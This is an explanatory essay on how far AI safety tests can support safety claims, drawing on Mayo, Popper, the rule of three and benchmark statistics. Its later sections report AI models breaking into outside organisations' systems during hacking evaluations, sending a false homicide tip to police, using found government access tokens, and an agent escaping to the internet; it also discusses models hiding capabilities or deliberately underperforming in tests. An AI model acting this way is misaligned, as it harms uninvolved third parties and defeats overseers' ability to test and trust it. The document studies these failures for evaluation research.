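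These figures are correct only if the developer would also have reported a bad result. Mayo compares selective reporting to a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, runs the 520 prompts on each, and releases one that produces no harmful responses. If all ten have a harm rate of 0.6% and their results are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The severity of the claim "below 0.6%" therefore falls from 0.96 to 0.64, even though the released model's test record is the same as it would be if the developer had tested only that version.

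### How this differs from Popper

Mayo took the word "severity" from Popper, who in her view "never adequately defined it". For Popper, a test is severe if the theory predicts a result that would be unlikely given everything else we accept. Suppose ten earlier models have passed the same 520 prompts, so everyone expects the next one to pass too. The test is no longer very severe by Popper's definition, but it is as severe as before by Mayo's, because a model with a harm rate of 0.6% still has only a 4% chance of passing.

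Popper's and Mayo's measures also rank bold claims differently. If every harm rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before the test, Popper's formula gives "below 0.6%" a corroboration of 0.993 and "below 0.1%" a corroboration of 0.996. The bolder claim scores slightly higher, although the test was much less likely to expose it if it was false. Mayo's measure scores the bolder claim much lower. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), a post on her blog, agrees that a theory with more content has more chances of failing, but says the theory gains from this only if it passes a test that would probably have found its flaws.

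Popper also required testers to sincerely try to refute the hypothesis. Mayo's requirement is about what the procedure can detect, not the tester's attitude. A bored technician can run a severe test, and a month of sincere attempts to break a model isn't a severe test if the prompts would never have worked.

AI safety researchers sometimes cite Popper and Mayo together. For example, Navaie (2026) refers to both in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* when he says that safety claims should be treated as conjectures that must survive severe tests. Anyone who follows this advice still has to choose between Popper's and Mayo's definitions of a severe test, and Mayo's is more useful to a developer deciding whether a passed test is reassuring.

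### Positive controls

To use Mayo's definition, we need to know how likely a test was to find the fault if it were present. We could calculate this for the 520 prompts from an assumed harm rate. Testers usually can't calculate it for a red-team search, so they have to try the search on something they know has the fault, which is called a positive control.

Mayo describes weighing herself on three scales before a trip to Britain. Each scale shows three extra pounds when she holds three copies of her one-pound book. When she returns, all three show that she has gained at least four pounds, and they still weigh the books correctly. She concludes that she really has gained weight, because it would be an absurd coincidence if all three scales worked for books and went wrong only for her. If they had shown no gain, their accuracy with the books would have given her equally good grounds for believing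 that.

In an AI test, the control is a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Testers estimate the detection rate as the share of attempts in which their procedure brings out that capability. But Kaur points out that they also need the false-alarm rate, which here means how often the same procedure draws harmful output from models whose risk is acceptable.

Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of sound ones. A null result is then nine times as likely from a sound model (90%) as from an unsafe one (10%). If the campaign succeeded against 85% of sound models and still 90% of unsafe ones, a null result would be only 1.5 times as likely from a sound model (15%) as from an unsafe one (10%). Five independent null results from this second campaign would together be about 7.6 times as likely from a sound model, which is still weaker evidence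 than one null result from the first. Kaur chose these rates as an illustration, and they are not measurements of any real procedure.

Both campaigns break 90% of unsafe models, so a red team that reports only this success rate hasn't told us how much its failure to break a model is worth. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed against them. The false-alarm rate is even harder to estimate, because testers need models they already know are acceptable. Testers who can only put an upper limit on this rate can still use it to calculate the minimum a null result is worth.

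Testers also have to count trials correctly. An expert who sends a model 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last response, has run one campaign, and treating it as 100 independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. To repeat the test independently, testers have to start again with a different operator, or at least a different random seed, and carry nothing over from the first attempt.

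A control can also mislead if it differs from the model under test. Mayo could rule out her scales behaving differently for objects of unknown weight, since a scale can't detect whether anyone knows an object's weight. An AI model, however, may be able to detect that it is being tested. If the reference model shows its capability openly and the model under test hides it, the detection rate measured on the first will overstate the rate for the second. Mayo requires a test to be likely to expose each way a claim could be false, so a null result is hardly a severe test of whether a model is hiding a capability.

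### The base-rate objection

Severity doesn't behave like the probability that a claim is true. The 520 harmless responses give "below 0.1%" a severity of 0.41. If that were a probability, "0.1% or above" would have a probability of 0.59, but its severity is zero, because no result could have agreed with it less.

Bayesians object that we need to know how probable the claim is. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, describes an example of the kind used by the philosopher Colin Howson. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test for it gives the wrong answer for 5% of people who have the disease and 5% of people who don't. A person picked at random tests positive. The claim "This person has the disease" seems to have passed a severe test, because someone without the disease would have had a 95% chance of a negative result. But among 100,000 people we would expect 95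 true positives and 4,995 false ones, so the probability that this person has the disease is about 2%. Howson concluded that inferring the disease from the positive result would be wrong nearly every time.

For a similar case with the 520 prompts, suppose 99 out of 100 comparable models have a harm rate of 0.6% and the other has a rate of 0.05%. If we pick one at random and it gives no harmful responses, the claim that its rate is below 0.6% has passed with a severity of about 0.96, but the probability that the claim is true is only about 15%.

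Mayo replies that Howson has applied her method to a problem it isn't meant for. When we pick a patient at random from a population with a known rate of disease, we should use Bayes's theorem, and frequentist statisticians have always said so. Tests of severity are for hypotheses that have no known frequency of this kind, and she thinks most hypotheses in science don't. Dethier finds the same distinction in the work of Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, and thinks Mayo is clearly right that her account doesn't commit the fallacy.

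Another critic, Peter Achinstein, argues more carefully that even if Mayo's method commits no fallacy, passing a severe test isn't a good enough reason to believe a claim unless the claim is also probable. Mayo (2019) answers in *Severe Testing* that finding well-tested claims and finding probable ones are different goals. Physicists had long thought the Higgs particle probably existed, but they still wanted to test the claim well, which they did in about 2012. Dethier supports her with the example of a 10,000-ticket lottery. The probability that your ticket has lost is 99.99%, but many philosophers would say you don't *know* that it has lost, since you would believe the same thing if it had won.

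Mayo also gives an example in which using the base rate seems wrong. Isaac lives in a town where, because of poverty and bad schools, only one student in 1,000 is ready for college. He passes a readiness test with the same 5% error rates. A Bayesian who uses the town's rate as the prior probability will still think there is only a 2% chance that Isaac is ready, so taking the test hardly helped him. Dethier thinks this won't persuade a committed Bayesian, who can reply that a bad prior gives a bad answer, just as a false premise does in logic.

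A developer's model is more like Isaac than the patient, because nobody picked it at random from a population with a known rate of faults. Mayo's reply to Howson is therefore reasonable here too. But the developer has to decide whether to release the model, which depends partly on how likely it is to be dangerous. The 20% prior in the earlier example was crude, but without some such estimate, the developer can't tell from a severity of 0.96 whether the remaining risk is 15% or 0.15%.

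### Testing what an algorithm predicts

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, uses Mayo's idea to design a test for a fault in algorithms. An algorithm built to predict one thing sometimes mainly predicts another. For example, a law school might want to know which applicants will do well and get an algorithm that is better at identifying which ones are white. In Coston's sense, an algorithm has discriminant validity if it predicts its intended outcomes better than it predicts an outcome it shouldn't.

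Coston's test starts by assuming that the algorithm has the fault, and passes it only if the data would be very unlikely if that were true. The design limits the chance of wrongly passing a faulty algorithm to 5%, but sets no such limit on wrongly failing a good one. This puts the burden of proof on the algorithm's developer. A developer could make the 520-prompt test easier to pass by using fewer prompts, whereas an algorithm tested on too little data will usually fail Coston's test.

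Coston tried it on records of American law students, using three models that use admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. One was an ordinary statistical model, and the other two used a training method meant to remove information about race or gender. She adjusted each model's scores separately for each outcome to give the best forecasts. Then, for every student, she ranked the errors in predicting first-year grades, final grades, bar exam success, and either race or gender.

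The ordinary model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 46% of students and the best predicted for only 2%. It failed for race, which was the best predicted for 91%. The model trained to remove information about gender also passed for gender, but the one trained to remove information about race still failed for race. Coston says this raises serious doubts about whether the ordinary model is predicting academic success.

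The failures on race are weaker evidence than they look, because 93% of the students in the records were white. Suppose a model's scores had nothing to do with race. After Coston's adjustment, it would forecast a 93% chance of being white for everyone, which is nearly right for 93% of students. If its scores had nothing to do with first-year grades either, it would forecast a 50% chance of above-median grades for everyone, which isn't close for any student. So the test could easily raise a false alarm about a model that contained no information about race.

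Other evidence also counts against the ordinary model. It scores a randomly chosen white student above a randomly chosen non-white student 89% of the time, but it scores a student with above-median first-year grades above one with below-median grades only 63% of the time. For the model trained to remove information about race, the correlation between score and race was only 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary model. Its failure may largely reflect the number of white students in the data.

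Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, on records from Broward County in Florida. She asked whether its scores predicted re-arrest within two years better than they predicted whether the defendant was under 25, or was Black. It failed clearly for age and narrowly for race. For race, the *p*-value (the chance of a result at least this favourable if the scores did not predict re-arrest better than race) was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025 she used because she was testing two claims at once. Mayo warns against reducing results to a crude pass or fail, which here would hide how close the race result was to the limit.

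Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive, since the algorithm may have the fault or there may have been too little data to show that it doesn't. She also cautions that passing her test doesn't show that an algorithm is fair or ready to use. An algorithm that predicts re-arrest better than age does may still be a poor guide to crime, because many crimes go undetected and the police arrest some groups more readily than others.

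### Severity and Salmon's problem

Unlike Popper, Mayo accepts that passing a test can be positive evidence for a claim that goes beyond the data. She calls this induction, and believes our ability to construct arguments like the one about the scales is the basis for solving the problem of induction. Her account gives Salmon's engineer a better reason to rely on well-tested mechanics than having "nothing else to go on". If the theory were wrong in a way that mattered for bridges, the tests would probably have shown it.

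But this covers only the errors that the tests could have shown. Consider the claim "This model's harm rate will be below 0.6% next month." If the rate rises above that next month, the claim is false, but today's 520 prompts will still have produced no harmful responses. The severity of 0.96 carries over to next month only if we assume the rate will stay the same. Salmon would ask what justifies that assumption, since the calculation takes it for granted. Mayo could run the prompts again next month, or look for reasons why the rate might change, but there would always be a later month that she hadn't tested.

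We also need further assumptions to apply a result to new conditions, even if we ignore Hume's doubts about the future. Mayo describes how doctors came to believe that hormone replacement therapy protected women from heart disease. Study after study found that women who took hormones had less heart disease. But these women were also healthier, better educated and less obese than the others, and repeating the same kind of study was unlikely to reveal that these advantages explained the result. When researchers ran a large randomized trial, they found that the treatment increased the risk of heart disease.

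Adding more prompts of the same kind to a test can still leave some failures undetected. If all 520 prompts in a test are in English, a model that refuses harmful requests in English but answers them in Welsh will pass. Another 10,000 English prompts would let the developer make a much stronger claim about English requests, but the model would pass those too.

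## What would refute a claim that an AI system is safe?

Suppose a model has passed safety tests given only in English, and it then answers a request in Welsh with instructions for making a weapon. If the developer had claimed that the model never gives such instructions, the claim is false. If the claim was that it gives them less than once in a million uses, one response doesn't show whether the claim is true. If the developer said only that the risk was acceptable, nobody can tell whether the response counts against the claim until the developer explains what "acceptable" means.

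### What each kind of claim rules out

"The model can do X" means that some way of using the model gets X done. This is a claim that something exists, so one success proves it, but no number of failures can refute it. The success has to be genuine, however. A model that guesses at questions with four possible answers will be right about a quarter of the time, so testers need to check that it can succeed repeatedly.

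"The model cannot do X" means that there is no way to get the model to do X, so one genuine success refutes it, but no number of failed attempts can prove it. "The model never does X" can also be refuted by one success and not proved by failed attempts, but it is a weaker claim, because a model may be able to do X and always refuse. Testers can sometimes refute "cannot" without refuting "never" by training a copy of the model to stop refusing. If the copy then does X, the original probably had the necessary knowledge too, unless the extra training supplied it.

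No single result contradicts the claim that a model responds harmfully less than once in a million uses. But a harmful response in the first 1,000 uses would count heavily against it, because if the claim were true, the chance of seeing one so soon would be less than one in 1,000. One harmful response in two million uses would be no evidence against it. The claim also depends on which uses we count. If only one request in ten million is in Welsh, the model could answer every Welsh request harmfully and stay within the limit. That could change if attackers heard about the fault and started writing in Welsh.

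The claim that an AI system's risk is acceptable combines a prediction about harm with a judgement about how much harm to tolerate. The developer can make the prediction testable, for example by claiming that people with no training in biology will plan dangerous experiments no better with the model than with a search engine. A human trial could provide strong evidence against that prediction. The developer has to defend the judgement in some other way, because no trial could refute it.

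### Lower bounds without upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. For example, if a model breaks into 60 of 100 test computers, it can break into at least those 60. To show that it can't break into more, evaluators would have to show that no prompt, tool or further training would get it into any of the other 40.

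Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skills. In the initial tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Google researchers then ran the same model with different scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. It exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Treating the initial 5% as an upper limit would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of 20.

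Strictly speaking, even a lower bound applies only to the tasks tested. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but attackers don't choose their tasks from a standard set.

Barnett and Thiergart also say that evaluations don't provide strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, but this claim is too sweeping. A null result can be strong evidence if the test has a high detection rate. But evaluators often don't know the detection rate, and Barnett and Thiergart are right that nobody has a principled way to tell how close an evaluator has come to a model's best performance.

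### The assumptions behind an inability claim

Evaluators can deduce from a model's failure on a test that it can't do a dangerous task if they assume that the test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous task and that they have brought out everything the model can do. Under these assumptions, a model that could do the dangerous task would pass the test. So if the model fails, either it can't do the task or one of the assumptions is false.

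In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They list three assumptions behind tests of existing models and seven behind forecasts about future ones. The forecasts rely on precursor capabilities, which are skills that evaluators expect a model to show before it becomes dangerous.

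| Models | Assumption | Can developers justify it, in Barnett and Thiergart's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm | Possibly for misuse by people; much harder for a model acting on its own |
| Existing | A model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous task | Possibly for misuse; unclear how for a model acting on its own |
| Existing | Evaluators have brought out the model's abilities adequately | Possibly for misuse, if evaluators have better access than attackers; unclear how for a model acting on its own |
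| Future | Evaluators have considered every way the next models could cause harm | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for models acting on their own |
| Future | The test tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities | Much as for existing models |
| Future | Dangerous capabilities can't arise without the precursors | Not at present |
| Future | Evaluators have brought out the precursor capabilities adequately | Much as for existing models |
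| Future | Precursors appear early enough for evaluators to catch them | Not at present |
| Future | Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers report it honestly |
| Future | Evaluators can forecast capabilities accurately | Not yet, because they have no track record |

Under their proposal, regulators could halt development if tests revealed too much danger or if a developer couldn't justify its assumptions. Since they think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, a regulator who applied this rule strictly today would stop much of the work. But publishing the assumptions is useful even without the threat of a halt, because it gives critics something to refute. Someone who doubts that a model has to pass the test tasks before it can do the dangerous one can look for a model that fails the test tasks but can still do the dangerous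 one.

Barnett and Thiergart also want developers to commit in advance to "red lines", which are test results that would make them stop until they had a better argument for safety. Popper similarly wanted testers to agree beforehand on what would refute a theory. Barnett and Thiergart expect that after a bad result, developers will be under pressure to make a quick, incomplete fix, or to argue that the science of evaluation is too young to justify stopping.

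### Can strong elicitation set a practical limit?

A developer can reply that nobody needs to know the absolute limit of what a model can do. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could solve 50% of a set of tasks. Skilled evaluators with plenty of time, good tools and permission to retrain the model get it to solve 10%. The developer argues that this margin is large enough, because attackers are unlikely to get the model to solve five times as many tasks.

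Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this argument when the risk is people misusing a model, because evaluators then only have to be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. A developer can give evaluators an advantage by letting them fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. That advantage largely disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or somebody steals them. Evaluators may also be unable to match a government's specialists. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to bring out all of a model's abilities.

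The buffer overflow example counts against weak elicitation more than against strong elicitation with a margin, since evaluators who had used the better scaffolding wouldn't have reported 5%. But it shows that a fivefold margin can be far too small. To choose a margin sensibly, we would need to know how much other people had later improved on evaluators' best efforts. If other people had tried with 20 earlier models and never more than doubled the evaluators' score, the developer would have a good reason to trust a fivefold margin for a similar model. Popper couldn't accept this reason, because it is inductive.

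The developer could then claim that nobody with less skill, time and access than the evaluators can make the model dangerous using today's methods. This claim sets a practical upper bound, and testers can try to refute it by giving a second team the resources of a likely attacker. Like Popper's statements about corroboration, the claim needs a date, because people may find better ways to use the model after its release.

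A margin is much less reassuring if the worry is that a model will act on its own. The model might use abilities that no evaluator had brought out, or it might deliberately do badly in tests. Fine-tuning may overcome deliberate failure if evaluators can train the model on examples of success, such as known software flaws, but they have no examples of attacks that nobody has thought of.

### When the test is wrong

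When a model fails a task, the model may be weak, the evaluators may have used it badly, or the test may be broken. This is Duhem's problem, and it affected SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming ability. Each of its 500 problems describes a fault in a real open-source project. The model must fix the code, and hidden automated tests determine whether the fix is correct. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the faulty ones.

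OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faulty problems remained. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The audit found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that wasn't in the description. A further 5.1% had other faults.

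The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. But even if the other 362 problems are sound, about 16% of the 500 are faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the faulty problems could account for most of the remaining failures.

OpenAI's criticism of the test wasn't *ad hoc*, because its engineers identified specific faults that other people could check. Still, developers have more reason to look for faults in a test when their models do badly. Auditing only the problems that a model failed also won't reveal tests that accept wrong answers.

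Successes were also misleading. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some problems or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on the project's release notes. So even the claim that a model *can* do something depends on the auxiliary assumption that it had not already memorized the answer.

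For safety, a test that rejects correct solutions is usually worse than one that accepts wrong ones, because it makes the model look less capable than it is. OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming as part of its framework for managing severe risks. It recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but the news site NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too.

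### When the set-up gets the blame

Developers can also blame a test when a model does something harmful in it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models seemed to have mistaken real computers for part of the exercise.

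The following month, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had also broken into another organisation's systems during testing. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the testing company that also provided the environments in Anthropic's incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts these cases with one at OpenAI, in which an AI agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet.

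Whoever was at fault, the breaches refute the claims that these models never break into the systems of uninvolved organisations and that the tests couldn't harm outsiders. They don't refute the claim that the models will leave a system alone if told it is real and off limits, because Anthropic's prompts hadn't said which systems were off limits. They also don't refute claims about Anthropic's released products, which have safeguards that Anthropic left out of these tests.

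Anthropic's first explanation was testable. If the models attacked real systems only because they thought the systems were simulated, they should have stopped once they had good evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in its recorded run and changed the evidence it received. In September, Anthropic reported that clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to what the model did, and that it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, but had assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that the company hadn't authorised the attack.

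The faulty set-up therefore seems to explain more of Opus 4.7's behaviour than of Mythos 5's. Anthropic revised its diagnosis and admitted relying too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now also blames recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the models continue. It has found a fourth incident, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate all four.

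The incidents also refuted any claim that Anthropic's pre-release checks would reveal misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

In October, Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* described unsanctioned acts by Claude models in evaluations unrelated to hacking. One model, told to perform example tasks on random web pages, sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Another, asked to work out where a photo was taken, found access tokens for a government map and used them to get at its data. Such cases make it harder to blame the models' behaviour on one company's faulty exercises.

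### A repaired model is a new model

When developers find a fault, they usually try to train it away, but "Claude Mythos 5 never breaks into real systems" remains false however well its successors behave. Training changes a model's weights, so the developer is making a new claim about a new model, and the old model's test results are only indirect evidence for the new claim. Training may also introduce a fault that the old model didn't have.

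Anthropic reports that its tests failed to reveal the importance of a change in training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. Only one practised on tasks meant to teach it to respect limits, such as impossible tasks where it earned a reward only by accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the practice was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse.

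A repair is *ad hoc* if it gives testers nothing new to check. Suppose the developer trains a model to refuse the Welsh request that exposed its fault, repeats the request, and announces that the model is safe. The model's refusal is very weak evidence, because the developer trained it to give that response. Changing the claim to "The model never gives instructions for making weapons, except in Welsh" would also be *ad hoc*.

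A better repair starts with a hypothesis about the cause. The developer might suspect that the model refuses reliably only in languages common in its safety training. If so, the model should also fail in other rare languages, and training it in some of them may improve its behaviour in the rest. Testers can check this with languages the developer left out of this additional training.

Anthropic tested its own fix in a similar way. It took a partly trained version of Mythos 5, trained it further on more of the tasks about limits, and compared it with the released model on 12 simulated scenarios kept out of training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the retrained version's reasoning averaged about 2.8 and the released model's about 4.1. This is evidence that the extra training helps. But Anthropic had designed the scenarios to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and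 other existing models, which may have exaggerated the difference. It also couldn't find a single root cause of the problem.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6 on the same scenarios. Anthropic says it hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, so it probably hadn't tuned these models to pass. They did less well in a simulated hacking exercise, which Anthropic ran 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke the models, so these rates don't estimate how often they would cause harm in ordinary use. Whenever the newer models did something severely harmful, they had correctly described the environment as simulated. The results still refute the claim that the newer models never take such actions in a simulation.

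Other repairs change the test rather than the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to check that every exercise has a solution, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". These changes should prevent some breaches. But a model that passes the new test without breaking into anything may still have the tendencies that led Mythos 5 to attack real systems, because the test no longer creates the conditions that exposed them.

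## How much does a test with no failures show about rare failures?

Even a sound test can miss a rare failure. Suppose the developer's 520 prompts are typical of the requests the model will receive in use, and nobody mis-scores a response. Suppose also that the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chance of a harmful response in the next. Under these favourable assumptions, we can calculate how high the harm rate could be and still go undetected.

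### The rule of three

If a model responds harmfully with probability p on each trial, it responds harmlessly with probability 1 − p. The chance of two harmless responses in a row is (1 − p)², and the chance of n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that n clean trials leave reasonably open, we look for the value of p that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

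Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were claiming that no patient had died in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

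For 520 prompts, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.58%, and the exact calculation gives 0.57%, or one in 174. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But the result doesn't exclude a rate of 0.57%, at which a million requests would produce 5,700 harmful responses.

"95% confidence" in the limit means that if the failure rate were above it, testers would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains for self-driving cars. Like a severity of 0.95, this isn't a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, although the two almost coincide if we considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before the test. Another common way of representing ignorance, which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, gives a 95% probability that the rate is below about 0.37%. *The Role of Informative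 Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that such ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends using whatever real information is available instead.

Cautious limits can also mislead people who combine them. If a regulator adds up the upper limits for ten kinds of harm, the total is accurate only if all ten rates are near their highest plausible values at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits this way makes the result more pessimistic than the original 5% standard.

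### How many prompts are enough?

Kaur applies this arithmetic to AI safety benchmarks in a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company. Kaur calls the mathematics "elementary", but safety reports often ignore its consequences. A model with an unacceptable harm rate may show no failures in a test by luck, which Kaur calls false certification. The chance of this is again (1 − p)ⁿ.

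| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result with 520 prompts | With 2,100 | With 10,000 | Prompts needed to keep the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

The number of prompts needed grows as 1/p, so ruling out a failure ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts. The developer's 520 prompts are more than enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but a model that responds harmfully to one request in 1,000 would still pass more often than not.

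A developer should therefore decide what failure rate is tolerable before choosing the number of prompts. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires evaluators to fix a maximum rate in advance and count the claim as supported only if the upper confidence limit is no higher than that. If the limit is higher, the claim is "unresolved", even if the test found no failures. For a maximum rate of 10%, 29 clean trials would be enough, but the developer's 520 clean responses would leave the claim unresolved if the maximum were 0.1%.

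Kaur also compares eight published test suites, but only by size, assuming the same harm rates for each. Those rates are based on published estimates for other models and tests. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed for a rate of 1%, and none has the 2,995 needed for a rate of 0.1%.

The suites do worse at comparing models. Suppose one model has a harm rate of 1% and a newer one 0.5%. In 520 prompts, we would expect about five harmful responses from the first and two or three from the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A standard statistical test would detect the improvement only 22.6% of the time, a percentage called the test's power. SafetyBench, the largest suite with 2,100 questions, has a power of 59.3%, and reaching 80% would take 3,679 prompts for each model. These figures don't rank the suites by quality, as Kaur acknowledges. SafetyBench consists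 of multiple-choice questions, and XSTest, the smallest suite, uses 250 *safe* prompts to test whether a model refuses too much.

For very rare harms, Kaur proposes that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence. Kaur assumes that no one can run more than 100,000 prompts. A test of that size with no failures can't halve the odds that the failure rate is p rather than half of p if p is below about one in 72,000. Automated testing can go well beyond that limit, though. The study of 313 harmful queries described earlier drew 10,000 outputs for each query, or more than three million per model. Testers can also count a milder, more common failure, such as a response that comes close to being harmful. They would then need an argument connecting near misses to the harm they are worried about.

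### Related prompts

We learn a lot about 313 queries by sampling three million outputs from them, but much less about other queries. Most benchmarks have a milder form of this problem, because they often include several versions of each prompt written from one template. If a model handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so a tester learns less from each extra version than from a new kind of prompt.

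In the extreme case, the developer's 520 prompts come from 52 templates, with ten versions of each, and the model always treats the ten versions alike. The developer has then run only 52 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 5.6%. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures is about 95% instead of 59%.

Real prompts are usually less closely related. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 prompts in a family and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. By the rule of three, that raises the upper limit on the failure rate to roughly 2%. This is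 an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the relation between prompts directly where it matters.

Reports often don't give readers enough information to make the correction. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported in its 2023 model card for Claude 2 that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four of 328 test cases. The 95% confidence interval for the harm rate per prompt is therefore 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of them were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so they would want to know the rate per response, which readers can't calculate from the card.

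When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate can depend heavily on what counts as one case. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an evaluation procedure on 20 components and found no false alarms, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Dividing the same data into 54 cases, also with no false alarms, lowers the limit to 5.4%. The paper bases its conclusion on the 20 components, where the limit was still below the 20% threshold set in advance. It describes the result as a bound on false alarms under the conditions tested, not as proof that the procedure never raises them.

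### Can a clean result outweigh a failure?

Kaur argues that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a single failure, even though one harmful response seems to count for more than any number of harmless ones. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one twice the other, by how probable each makes the result. The table gives the likelihood ratios for 520 prompts.

| Rates compared | No harmful responses | One harmful response |
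|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Favours 0.5% by 13.7 to 1 | Favours 0.5% by 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | Favours 0.1% by 1.7 to 1 | Favours 0.2% by 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Favours 0.05% by 1.3 to 1 | Favours 0.1% by 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | Favours 0.0005% by 1.003 to 1 | Favours 0.001% by 2 to 1 |

In the first row, both results favour the lower rate, and the clean result is the stronger evidence. We would expect about five harmful responses at a rate of 1%, so seeing only one is a reason to think the rate is lower. It is therefore misleading to say that the clean result "outweighs" the failure. The two results favour different rates only when the higher of the two rates is below about 0.27%. The clean result is stronger evidence when that higher rate is above about 0.13%, and the failure is stronger when it is below. For very rare harms, the clean result provides almost no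 evidence.

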